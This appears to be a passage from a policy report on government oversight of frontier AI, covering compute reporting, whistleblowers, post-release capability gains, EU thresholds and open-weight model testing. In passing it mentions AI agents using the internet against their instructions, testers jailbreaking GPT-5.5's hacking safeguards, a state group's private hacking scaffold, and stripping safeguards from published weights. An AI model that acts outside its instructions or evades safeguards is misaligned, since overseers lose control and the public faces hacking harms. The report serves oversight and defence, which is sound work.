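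Private assessors could supply more people than the government can hire, but they have a more direct conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays them. The White House Accord relies on such auditors. In early December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the six companies that signed the accord had agreed to hire them by December 31. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) called the arrangement self-regulatory. Americans for Responsible Innovation would allow private assessors only under government supervision, and only once enough competent ones exist. Until then, government staff would do all the work. Companies would pay assessors through a fund that the regulator runs, and no assessor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Eventually, the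 government would assign a second assessor to check each area of risk.

Examiners who read documents at the company don't need to build a central archive of every developer's secrets, which spies could target. A foreign service might recruit an examiner, but a handful of vetted officials adds little to the risk from the hundreds of employees who already have access.

### Following the computing power

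Running a model takes computing power that someone has to pay for, so there are records of it outside the teams that use the model. Some are outside the company, in cloud providers' bills, chip sellers' invoices and electricity meter readings. A developer could leave Heron out of a written report much more easily than it could hide every record of what Heron cost to run.

The United States briefly required some reporting of this kind under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. Companies had to tell the government about very large training runs and computing clusters. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, written while the order was in force, warned that the next administration might overturn these requirements and that the government had no clear channel for AI capability reports beyond those required.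 President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The total computing used for training would reveal little about internal use, so Chan and colleagues ask for a breakdown of computing by use. Suppose that in one quarter Heron's developer uses 40% of its computing for training, 25% for experiments, 20% to serve customers and 15% to run models for its own staff. By the next quarter, the staff share has doubled to 30%, while the customer share is still 20%. The company is probably giving much more of its own work to models. The Institute for Progress would add a comparison of the computing used for AI-designed and human-designed experiments, which would show whether models had started to direct the research.

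These figures are more useful when compared with the list of internal models. If the listed models account for only 85% of the computing used to run models for staff, an official can ask what used the other 15%, even without knowing the missing model's name. A match doesn't prove that the list is complete, because a company could record one model's work under another's name, and only an examiner with access to the job records could catch that.

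Chan and colleagues think the figures would be fairly easy to collect, since companies track computing closely to control costs. Companies would have to agree on categories, though, and a more efficient model could do twice the work without using more computing. The method also misses small uses of computing, so the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board before the Hugging Face attack would probably not have shown up in OpenAI's quarterly total.

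This is also some of the most commercially sensitive information a developer has, because it shows rivals how much computing the company can afford and what it is prioritizing. In 2024, many developers stopped publishing how much computing they used for their largest training runs. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might collect the figures as totals for the whole industry. That would protect the companies, but it would also hide a single company suddenly moving half its computing into internal research. Percentages for each company, held in confidence, would reveal less than raw quantities and still show such a shift.

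### Who can report from inside?

An employee can tell the government about a model that officials have never heard of and that isn't in any report. Whistleblowing is also the cheapest of the six instruments. It needs little more than legal protection, a secure way to contact officials, and officials who can understand what they are told.

Many employees at these companies are willing to speak up. In July 2026, more than 1,300 of them signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. But giving an opinion on policy is much safer than telling an official that a particular model recently got onto the internet.

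SB 53 protects "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from reporting to California's attorney general or a federal authority, or punish them for doing so. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

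At Heron's developer, this would cover someone on the safety team. It leaves out contractors and probably also the engineer who runs the research cluster, who may be the first to see something odd. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics of the industry wanted.

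California's general whistleblower law does protect employees in other jobs if they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. It could therefore protect the cluster engineer for reporting that the company had failed to submit a required summary. The engineer would have a weaker claim to protection for reporting something alarming but legal. Agents using the internet against their instructions in late May 2026 might well have fallen into that category, since employees knew of no harm to outsiders at that point.

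The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would cover reports about security vulnerabilities, breaches of the law, and dangers to public safety, public health or national security. If Congress passed it, the bill would help the cluster engineer.

Companies can reasonably fear that an unhappy employee will misunderstand an experiment or reveal secrets when complaining. A confidential channel to qualified officials addresses most of these concerns and gives employees an alternative to calling a journalist. Officials still have to check whether a tip is true. Under the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a whistleblower's report could trigger a special examination of the company, which would test the tip far better than a letter asking the company for comment.

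Whistleblowing may work less well as AI takes over more of the research. Employees can report only what they notice, and Chan and colleagues warn that automation could leave fewer people involved, with less detailed knowledge of the work.

### Finding a model that is not on the list

Suppose Heron's developer has a second internal model, Kestrel, and leaves it out of its quarterly report. The automation measures wouldn't reveal Kestrel, because they describe the whole company. A quarterly test wouldn't either, if the company presented Heron as its most capable model. If Kestrel used a lot of computing, the totals might not match the list, and an examiner could follow the discrepancy to the job records. If Kestrel were small, the government would depend on an examiner coming across it or an employee reporting it.

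This suggests starting by requiring developers to list their internal models, penalizing omissions, and better protecting anyone who reports one. None of that needs a new agency or a large budget. It would still take tests for officials to learn much about what Kestrel can do, and somebody would have to read the logs to learn what it had been doing.

| Instrument | Does a system exist? | What can it do? | How do people use it, and how does it behave? |
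|---|---|---|---|
| Written reports | Yes, if the law requires a full list and the company is honest | As the company describes it | In outline |
| Measures of automation | No, except where a new ability requires a notice | Only indirectly | For the company as a whole |
| Tests before first internal use | Yes, if the company gives notice | Yes, for the version tested | No |
| Tests by the calendar | Only the model that the company presents | Yes, for the version tested | No |
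| Officials or assessors on site | Yes, if they can search records freely | Partly, from the company's own tests | Yes, better than any other instrument |
| Computing figures | Sometimes, when the totals don't match the list | Very little | Roughly, by type of work |
| Whistleblowers | Yes, if someone knows and comes forward | Sometimes | Sometimes, especially when something has gone wrong |

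## How much can a model change after a government has tested it?

Officials at least know that a released model exists, but what it can do may still change. Heron failed a hacking exercise in May, then completed it for a customer in September with the same weights. This is a post-release enhancement, meaning any improvement after release that doesn't come from training a new model from the start. UK AISI has published some of the best measurements of how much a model can improve without new training. It found large gains in hacking and mathematics, and almost none in medical advice.

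### Six ways to improve a released model

Fine-tuning changes the weights. *FC-SWE* (2026) describes extra training that teaches a coding model to recover from its own failed attempts. With up to 11 tries at each problem, the tuned model solved 70.7% of the problems and the original solved 61.1%. The tuned model was also cheaper to run. To solve half the problems it needed about 3.2 million tokens per problem, compared with 8.2 million for the original. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and they serve as a rough measure of how much work it does.)

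Better scaffolding leaves the weights alone, as when Heron's customer had it write notes to itself and retry failed steps.

New tools can let a model check what it could previously only guess. With a debugger, for example, it can run a program to test whether a suspected flaw makes it crash, rather than judging from the code alone. Google DeepMind gave a model a debugger and a code browser in a system called Big Sleep. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes Big Sleep as the first agent built on a language model to find a "zero day", a security flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.

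A user can also pay for more computation per answer. If Heron has a 20% chance of breaking into a system on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Repeated tries help with break-ins because success is obvious, but they help less with medical advice, where the user may not know which of ten answers is right.

Several copies of a model can divide up a task. METR's testing scaffold Triframe has one copy suggest a strategy, several copies propose the next action, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action.

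Finally, the developer can update a hosted model without announcing it, because customers use whatever version the company is running. Two versions with the same name can differ a good deal. Anthropic gave UK AISI two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). If Anthropic had supplied only the earlier version, the institute would have underestimated the model.

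Developers also update safeguards after testing. UK AISI's testers found a way to make OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answer every malicious hacking request in their test set. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

### Compute-equivalent gain

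It is hard to compare the benefit of a debugger with that of ten extra tries, or a gain in mathematics with one in coding. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed converting every improvement into training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C, and an enhancement raises the model's score. If an unenhanced model would have needed compute C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, the factor by which training compute would have had to grow.

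One example is Toolformer, a small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On a mathematics test it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On that test, the fine-tuning therefore helped as much as increasing the model's training compute more than 20-fold, and it used about 0.1% of the original training compute.

| Enhancement | What it adds | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
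|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought | An instruction to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 times higher |
| Verification | A fine-tuned copy picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| LATS | A search through possible actions, with a memory of past failures | Over 10 | None | About 80 times higher |
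| Data cleaning | Fine-tuning on carefully prepared scientific papers | Over 67 in mathematics, about 5 in easier science tests | About 10% | Unchanged |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and took their data from papers whose authors had reason to choose flattering tests. The ratio also becomes very large when extra training barely improves results on a particular test. For one combination of techniques tested on mathematics, their formula gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they warned that some of their estimates looked implausibly high. A gain of 20 on a mathematics test also doesn't make a model 20 times bigger overall.

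Developers have since built some of these techniques into their models. Step-by-step reasoning, which users once had to ask for, became part of training with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated in 2025 that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training compute to match o1 on a test of graduate-level science questions. It based the estimate on the relationship between test scores and training compute for OpenAI's earlier models.

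Other tests and a pair of Claude models gave estimates centred on about 10, ranging from 1 to 100 for Claude. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute developers had already used. About half of Claude's gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. The figure of 10 is rough because Epoch AI had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from. It is the best indication of how much a developer could improve a model with a large update, because developers, unlike most customers, know how they trained the model.

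### What the tests of 2025 and 2026 found

UK AISI has studied extra computation more thoroughly than the other routes. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work there, gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than testers usually allow. The models could submit up to 999 answers to a task, and when a model's working record grew too long, the software replaced the older parts with a summary. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in five of those attempts the software told it whether its answers were right.

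| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
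| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The figures for software are low partly because the usual token limits were already generous. The institute found that scores on the two software tests were about 25% higher with a budget of 10 million tokens than with 1 million. The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot between models. HealthBench is the clearest case where extra tokens did not improve scores.

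Raising the token limit had the largest effect on hacking tasks. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* expressed the effect as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

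The limit matters so much because long tasks use far more tokens. The institute found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One of the simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from a higher limit than older ones did, so a low limit understates models' abilities more as they improve.

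The models themselves did not change in these experiments. An institute that stopped Heron at 2.5 million tokens in May might have recorded a horizon of 2 hours, and a criminal who used more tokens in June might have reached 14 hours with the same weights. The model already had the extra ability in May, and the institute could have found it by allowing more tokens, though it could not have found a gain that depended on a scaffold nobody had yet invented.

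The evidence on whether better scaffolds improve a model's performance is mixed. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared models in a basic scaffold with models in the best scaffolds that outsiders had built. In late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a software test by almost 40%, but the difference later seemed to shrink. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), two popular commercial scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, did no better than METR's own general ones. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give, and Codex with GPT-5 did so in only 14.5%.

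METR's result is reassuring for testers, who can't try every product on the market. But companies designed those two scaffolds for programmers who check the work as it goes, and METR ran them without a human. A scaffold that a skilled attacker builds for one kind of break-in could still add much more to what a model can do.

Goemans and colleagues group many of these improvements together as "non-model gains". They add another kind, "asset gain", which public tests can't measure. For example, a model might become much more dangerous if its user has classified data on undisclosed software flaws. They also report that a new method of combining answers let Qwen3-4B, a very small open-weight model, match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

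The paper was written mostly by Google DeepMind employees, and the company would benefit if governments shifted some attention from developers to cloud companies and customers. The paper acknowledges that the underlying model still limits what scaffolding and extra computation can achieve. But cheap improvements give more people access to a given level of AI capability, including people who could never train a model themselves.

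### A model that outgrows its legal category

Suppose a company trains a model called Wren with 3×10²⁵ operations. This exceeds the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, but is below the 10²⁶ at which California's SB 53 applies. After release, a customer uses ten times as much computation on each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) derives a rule of thumb from earlier research, by which this is equivalent to multiplying the training compute by about 10^0.7, or 5. The customer also fine-tunes Wren, which multiplies the equivalent training compute by another 4.

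If the two gains multiply, Wren now performs like a model trained with

3×10²⁵ × 5 × 4 = 6×10²⁶ operations,

which is six times California's threshold. Its legal compute count is still 3×10²⁵. Spending more on each answer involves no training. A fine-tune costing 1% of the original would raise the total only to 3.03×10²⁵, even if the law counted it. In the EU it probably wouldn't count, because the AI Act's Recital 111 refers to computation meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out.

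Gains from different changes often don't multiply. The changes may help with different tasks, so that Wren gains a factor of 4 in coding and a factor of 5 in mathematics, but not a factor of 20 in either. They may also fix the same mistakes. If fine-tuning teaches Wren to check its work, extra tries will have fewer errors to fix. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) gives an example of overlapping gains. Under the normal time limit, OpenAI's models scored much higher with Codex than with a simpler scaffold, but most of the difference came from the limit, because Codex helped mainly by saving time. A user who had already given the models more time would have gained much less by switching to Codex.

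Davidson and colleagues describe a coding system whose developers made six additions, one after another. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the additions slightly lowered it. Extra computation can also stop helping. Ord doubted that a model of GPT-4's generation could make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation.

Even if the two gains overlapped completely and only the larger counted, Wren would perform like a model trained with 1.5×10²⁶ operations, which is still above California's threshold. Gains can also reinforce each other. Extra thinking, for example, did little until developers trained models to reason.

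*Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that training thresholds still work as a first screen but can't be the whole of a regulatory system. Ord explains that counting the computation used per answer toward a legal threshold would be awkward, because the law would then have to regulate what each user does with a model as well as the model itself.

### The EU's one-third rule

If a customer changes Wren enough, the EU may treat the customer as the provider of a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover this case, and according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the customer becomes a provider when the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave that figure in August 2026.

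For Wren, one third of the original training compute is 10²⁵ operations. A fine-tune that uses 1% of the original compute takes 3×10²³ operations, about 33 times too few. Toolformer's 0.1% would be more than 300 times too little, and even the 10% used for the fine-tuning on scientific papers would be only about a third of the threshold. Scaffolding uses no training compute, so it can never reach the threshold. To become a provider, Wren's customer would have to use as much compute on the modification alone as it takes for the EU to presume that an entire model poses systemic risk.

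Freshfields explains that if the modifier doesn't know how much compute went into the original, the threshold for a model with systemic risk becomes one third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The 1% fine-tune would still use only one eleventh of that amount.

The rule is meant to decide who must provide documentation to the EU, and a high compute threshold makes sense for that purpose because a low one would cover thousands of small companies that adapt models for customer service or legal work. The guidelines are not binding, and they use compute only as a proxy for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore argue that a dangerous fine-tune counts even if it used little compute. But a modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, so officials would receive documentation but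 no new test results.

The one-third rule applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that when the original developer trains its model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however large the change. The developer stays responsible for it, but no update counts as a "new" model that would prompt officials to look again.

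### Testing again after release

An institute that retested the main models every three months would discover an improvement about six weeks late on average and three months late at worst. The computing for this is cheap. UK AISI reported that each attempt at a hacking task, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average. Its set of short hacking tasks has 71 tasks, so five attempts at each would cost about $3,550 per model. Testing ten models four times a year would cost about $142,000, or 1.4% of the $10 million a year that the American government's testing centre receives.

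Most of the expense comes from other work, such as writing new tasks when models have solved the old ones, reading the transcripts and fixing the software when it breaks. Biology tests with human volunteers cost far more than automated ones. METR, which measures public models, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its limited capacity delays some measurements and leads it to skip some models. An institute would also need the developer's help, because a public model with working safeguards should refuse to attempt many of the hacking tasks.

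Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best enhancements available. An institute that repeats its tests could add any scaffolds that have appeared since the last round. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public rankings of AI agents, research papers and code-sharing sites to find new scaffolds. METR's results suggest that a few scaffolds would be enough for testing ordinary software work.

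However, better scaffolds make it harder to compare one model with another. In one series of tests, UK AISI deliberately used a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI explains that without the limit, models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. An institute therefore needs to test a model under fixed conditions to track progress, and also with the strongest setup it can find to judge the danger.

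Public rankings of scaffolds also leave out private ones. In the autumn of 2025, according to Goemans and colleagues, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a private scaffold for hacking, a complex system around Claude Code.

### A margin in the first test

Testers can allow for later improvements by setting a warning threshold below the level they consider dangerous. In 2023, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts, and treated the warning threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR instead based its judgement of the risk on an aggressive forecast of how far time horizons would lengthen over the next six months.

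It is hard to choose the size of the margin. Suppose officials worry about any model that can complete 40-hour hacking tasks, and Heron manages 8-hour tasks with a small token limit. If they assume that a larger limit would lengthen this sevenfold, as it did in UK AISI's tests, Heron could reach 56 hours and they should act now. If they instead tested Heron with the larger limit, the margin would have to cover only new scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning methods. Nobody has a reliable number for how much those could add.

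A developer can lose months of sales because of a safety margin, while the government loses almost nothing. If the margin is too wide, every new model triggers an alarm and officials start to ignore the alarms. Goemans and colleagues expect the effect of extra computation, which follows fairly regular patterns, to be easier to forecast than the effect of scaffolding. They think even the current effect of classified data and other restricted assets is hard to measure.

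### Who decides whether a change is material?

Governments could require developers to report every material change to a released model. If the developer decides what "material" means, it can dismiss a series of small updates one by one, as it can with an internal model. A compute threshold is easy to check but can miss a lot, as the one-third rule shows. A rise in test scores would be a more relevant trigger, but someone would have to run the tests to find out whether there was anything to report.

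*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes the same uncertainty in EU law about how much a model must change to count as a new one, and mentions a proposal to settle it by comparing the model's behaviour before and after the change. The proposal is sensible in principle, but a comparison covers only the behaviours that somebody thought to test.

A regulator would probably do better to publish a short list of events that always require a notice: new weights under an existing model name, weaker safeguards, a new tool that lets the model act on other computers, or a much higher limit on how long it can work. The developer would report the event without judging its importance, and the institute would decide whether to test again. To catch gradual change, the regulator could also require a notice when the model's scores have risen by a set amount since the last government test.

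Developers update hosted models often, so even a short list could produce many notices, though a few lines would be enough for most of them. A notice is also of little use without access. In the GPT-5.5 case, UK AISI knew that OpenAI had changed the safeguards but couldn't check whether the change had worked.

Customers are harder to cover, because there are many of them and most make harmless changes. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) sets out ways to act through the original developer. The developer could test how much fine-tuning might increase risk, monitor what customers do, vet them before they fine-tune a model, or refuse fine-tunes that use more than a set amount of compute. Vetting and monitoring seem more useful than a compute limit, because a fine-tune that uses little compute can still make a model much more capable.

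### What hosted services could share

The company that runs a hosted model can see how customers use it. Many developers already scan requests for misuse and close offending accounts. If they shared what they learned with an institute, it could learn about methods that its own testers hadn't thought of. For example, an institute that had a description of the hacking system the Chinese group built around Claude Code could build a similar one and run its tests again.

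Scanning millions of accounts also flags innocent people. Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million accounts belong to people planning cyberattacks. A filter that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent accounts would produce about 10,000 false alarms. More than 99% of the flagged customers would have done nothing wrong, which is a strong argument against sending all their conversations to a government.

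Goemans and colleagues think such signals work best in combination. If half of the flagged attackers and 1% of the flagged innocent customers also used an unusual amount of computation, the list would shrink to 45 attackers and about 100 others. Employees could then look at a small part of those records and skip customers who had proved that they work in security. In practice, the second signal may be weaker, because heavy use of computation is becoming normal, and legitimate security companies use models much as attackers do.

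Developers could share a good deal without naming anyone. A monthly report might include the number of accounts closed for each kind of misuse, descriptions of any new scaffold or way around the safeguards, and how long the company took to notice it. Officials would need a court order or similar authority to get names and conversations. The counts would have the same weakness as OpenAI's list of incidents, but the descriptions would still be useful.

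This depends on the customer using a model that somebody else runs. If a customer rents computing power and installs a model on it, the cloud company can see the billing records and the pattern of use, but usually has no right to read the contents. Goemans and colleagues discuss identity checks for such customers, which critics consider incompatible with privacy rules. They also discuss automated scanning inside sealed hardware, which may need technical advances and may not be legal or affordable on the scale required. If someone downloads the weights and runs them at home, the cloud company doesn't even have billing records.

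## What can governments still observe once a model's weights are published?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, officials can learn much more about the model's capabilities but much less about how people use it. An institute can download the weights and test them for as long as it likes without asking permission, but nobody can read the logs of a private copy, close its user's account or recall it.

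### Testing without permission

The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American testing centre then called CAISI, is dated 22 days later. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without needing an agreement with Z.ai or even the company's knowledge. By contrast, UK AISI could not test Claude Mythos 5.1 until Anthropic chose to provide it.

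One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scores how far the model gets towards taking over a machine. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when given ten of the ExploitBench tasks, which involve real attack code but no stated bad intent.

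CAISI regularly tests Chinese open-weight models. Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish these evaluations, according to NIST, its parent agency. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. In November, it found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model yet, though still behind the leading American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro replaced Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model in April 2026.

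The most detailed comparison of hacking ability is UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had put K3 online on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% (slightly more than in CAISI's earlier test). K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20.

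The institutes also ran K3 through The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven of theirs. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker has already entered.

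The institutes published these results four days before the weights were due to be released. If they had found something alarming, their governments would have had that long to persuade a Chinese company to delay the release. After that, governments could have warned people about the model but could not have recalled the weights.

Even with good access to a model's weights, governments can't see the worst that the model can become. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with the safeguards Z.ai had trained into it, and did not test any copy with them removed. UK AISI made no special effort to elicit the full abilities of the open models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Fine-tuning and better scaffolding can raise a model's ability further, as they can with a hosted model. Since CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on particular systems, the public may not learn what it finds in later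 tests of open models.

### How many months behind?

The usual way to measure the lag between open and closed models is to take an open model's score, find the first closed model that reached it, and count the time between their releases. Raschka (2026) did this on December 3 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and found that Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind.

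Other estimates from 2026 are mostly between three and eight months. Epoch AI put the average since January at four months, using an index that combines many tests; its earlier estimate was three. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

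The estimates differ even for a single model. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro level with models about two months older, while CAISI placed it eight months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a general index from the company Artificial Analysis, gives an estimate closer to DeepSeek's.

| How the lag was measured | Closest closed model | DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag |
|---|---|---|
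| Tests that DeepSeek chose and reported | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI's 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's The Last Ones | Did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's tests in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

CAISI's method comes from school examinations. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions, and gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

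p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each of the five fields. It then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The lag follows from comparing V4 Pro's ability with the abilities of older American models.

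Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on material that resembles a public test, but they can't easily do this with a test they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. CAISI included two non-public benchmarks and committed to its list of tests before it saw the results.

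Easy tests also fail to show the gap. On one set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview 95.0%, though Mythos Preview is far better at hacking. A lag calculated from such a test would be close to zero. SemiAnalysis therefore compares the models of each era on benchmarks that were hard at the time.

A single release can also change how far behind open models appear to be. On the Artificial Analysis index, the widest gap on record was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest gap in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The lag also depends on which release date is used. K3 was online for 11 days before its weights were due, so a lag measured to the day it went online is 11 days too short for downloadable copies.

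Trends are even less certain than single estimates. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend in the Artificial Analysis index to predict that open models would catch up with closed ones on that date. Dborin did not take this very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka still found a gap of 93 days.

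For a government worried about hacking, AISI's figures of four to seven months are the most relevant. But they come from two open models released before the summer, and AISI warned against using the figures to predict how quickly open models would match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

### Counting the copies

Hugging Face shows how often people have downloaded each model on its site and lists the altered versions that people have uploaded. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on the site and reconstructed family trees from original models to their descendants. Alibaba said in September 2025 that people had made more than 170,000 derivatives of its Qwen models.

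Most of these derivatives are harmless, and many are barely altered. A derivative might be a compressed version that fits on a smaller computer, or a version that someone trained to answer questions about tax law. Laufer and colleagues also found that a derivative's description tends to be shorter and more formulaic than its parent's, so uploaders tend to say less about copies further from the original.

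The counts leave out the copies that would worry a government most, because someone who removes a model's safeguards to hack hospitals doesn't have to upload the result. Download figures are also a poor measure of use. A company might download a model once and serve it to a million customers, while an automated system might download it again every night. CAISI's download of GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face would also have been hard to distinguish from a criminal's.

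Some hosted services count requests, which is closer to measuring use. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many models, handled 97.5 million queries to DeepSeek V3.1 within four weeks of its release, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Customers who reach an open model this way have accounts, and the service can keep logs, but there is no such record when people run the weights themselves.

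Although there are many open models, Interconnects, a newsletter about them, describes their adoption as concentrated in very few. An institute that thoroughly tested five or six model families would therefore cover most of what people use.

### Can developers make a published model safer?

Anyone who has the weights can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests, usually at little cost. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to consider what the model could do for someone who has removed its safeguards.

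Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker with a large budget could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained one version to be as useful as possible for biological threats, with access to web browsing, and another to solve hacking challenges. Both did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. In biology, the altered model was slightly more capable than other open models.

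This is the right kind of test because it measures the model an attacker could have, not only the one released. But it used the methods and tools of August 2025, and the weights will still be available when people have better methods and tools. OpenAI also ran the test itself. An outside institute could repeat it with the published weights, though it might not have OpenAI's computing power or training methods.

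Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), including UK AISI researchers, tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models remained poor at the subject even after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many.

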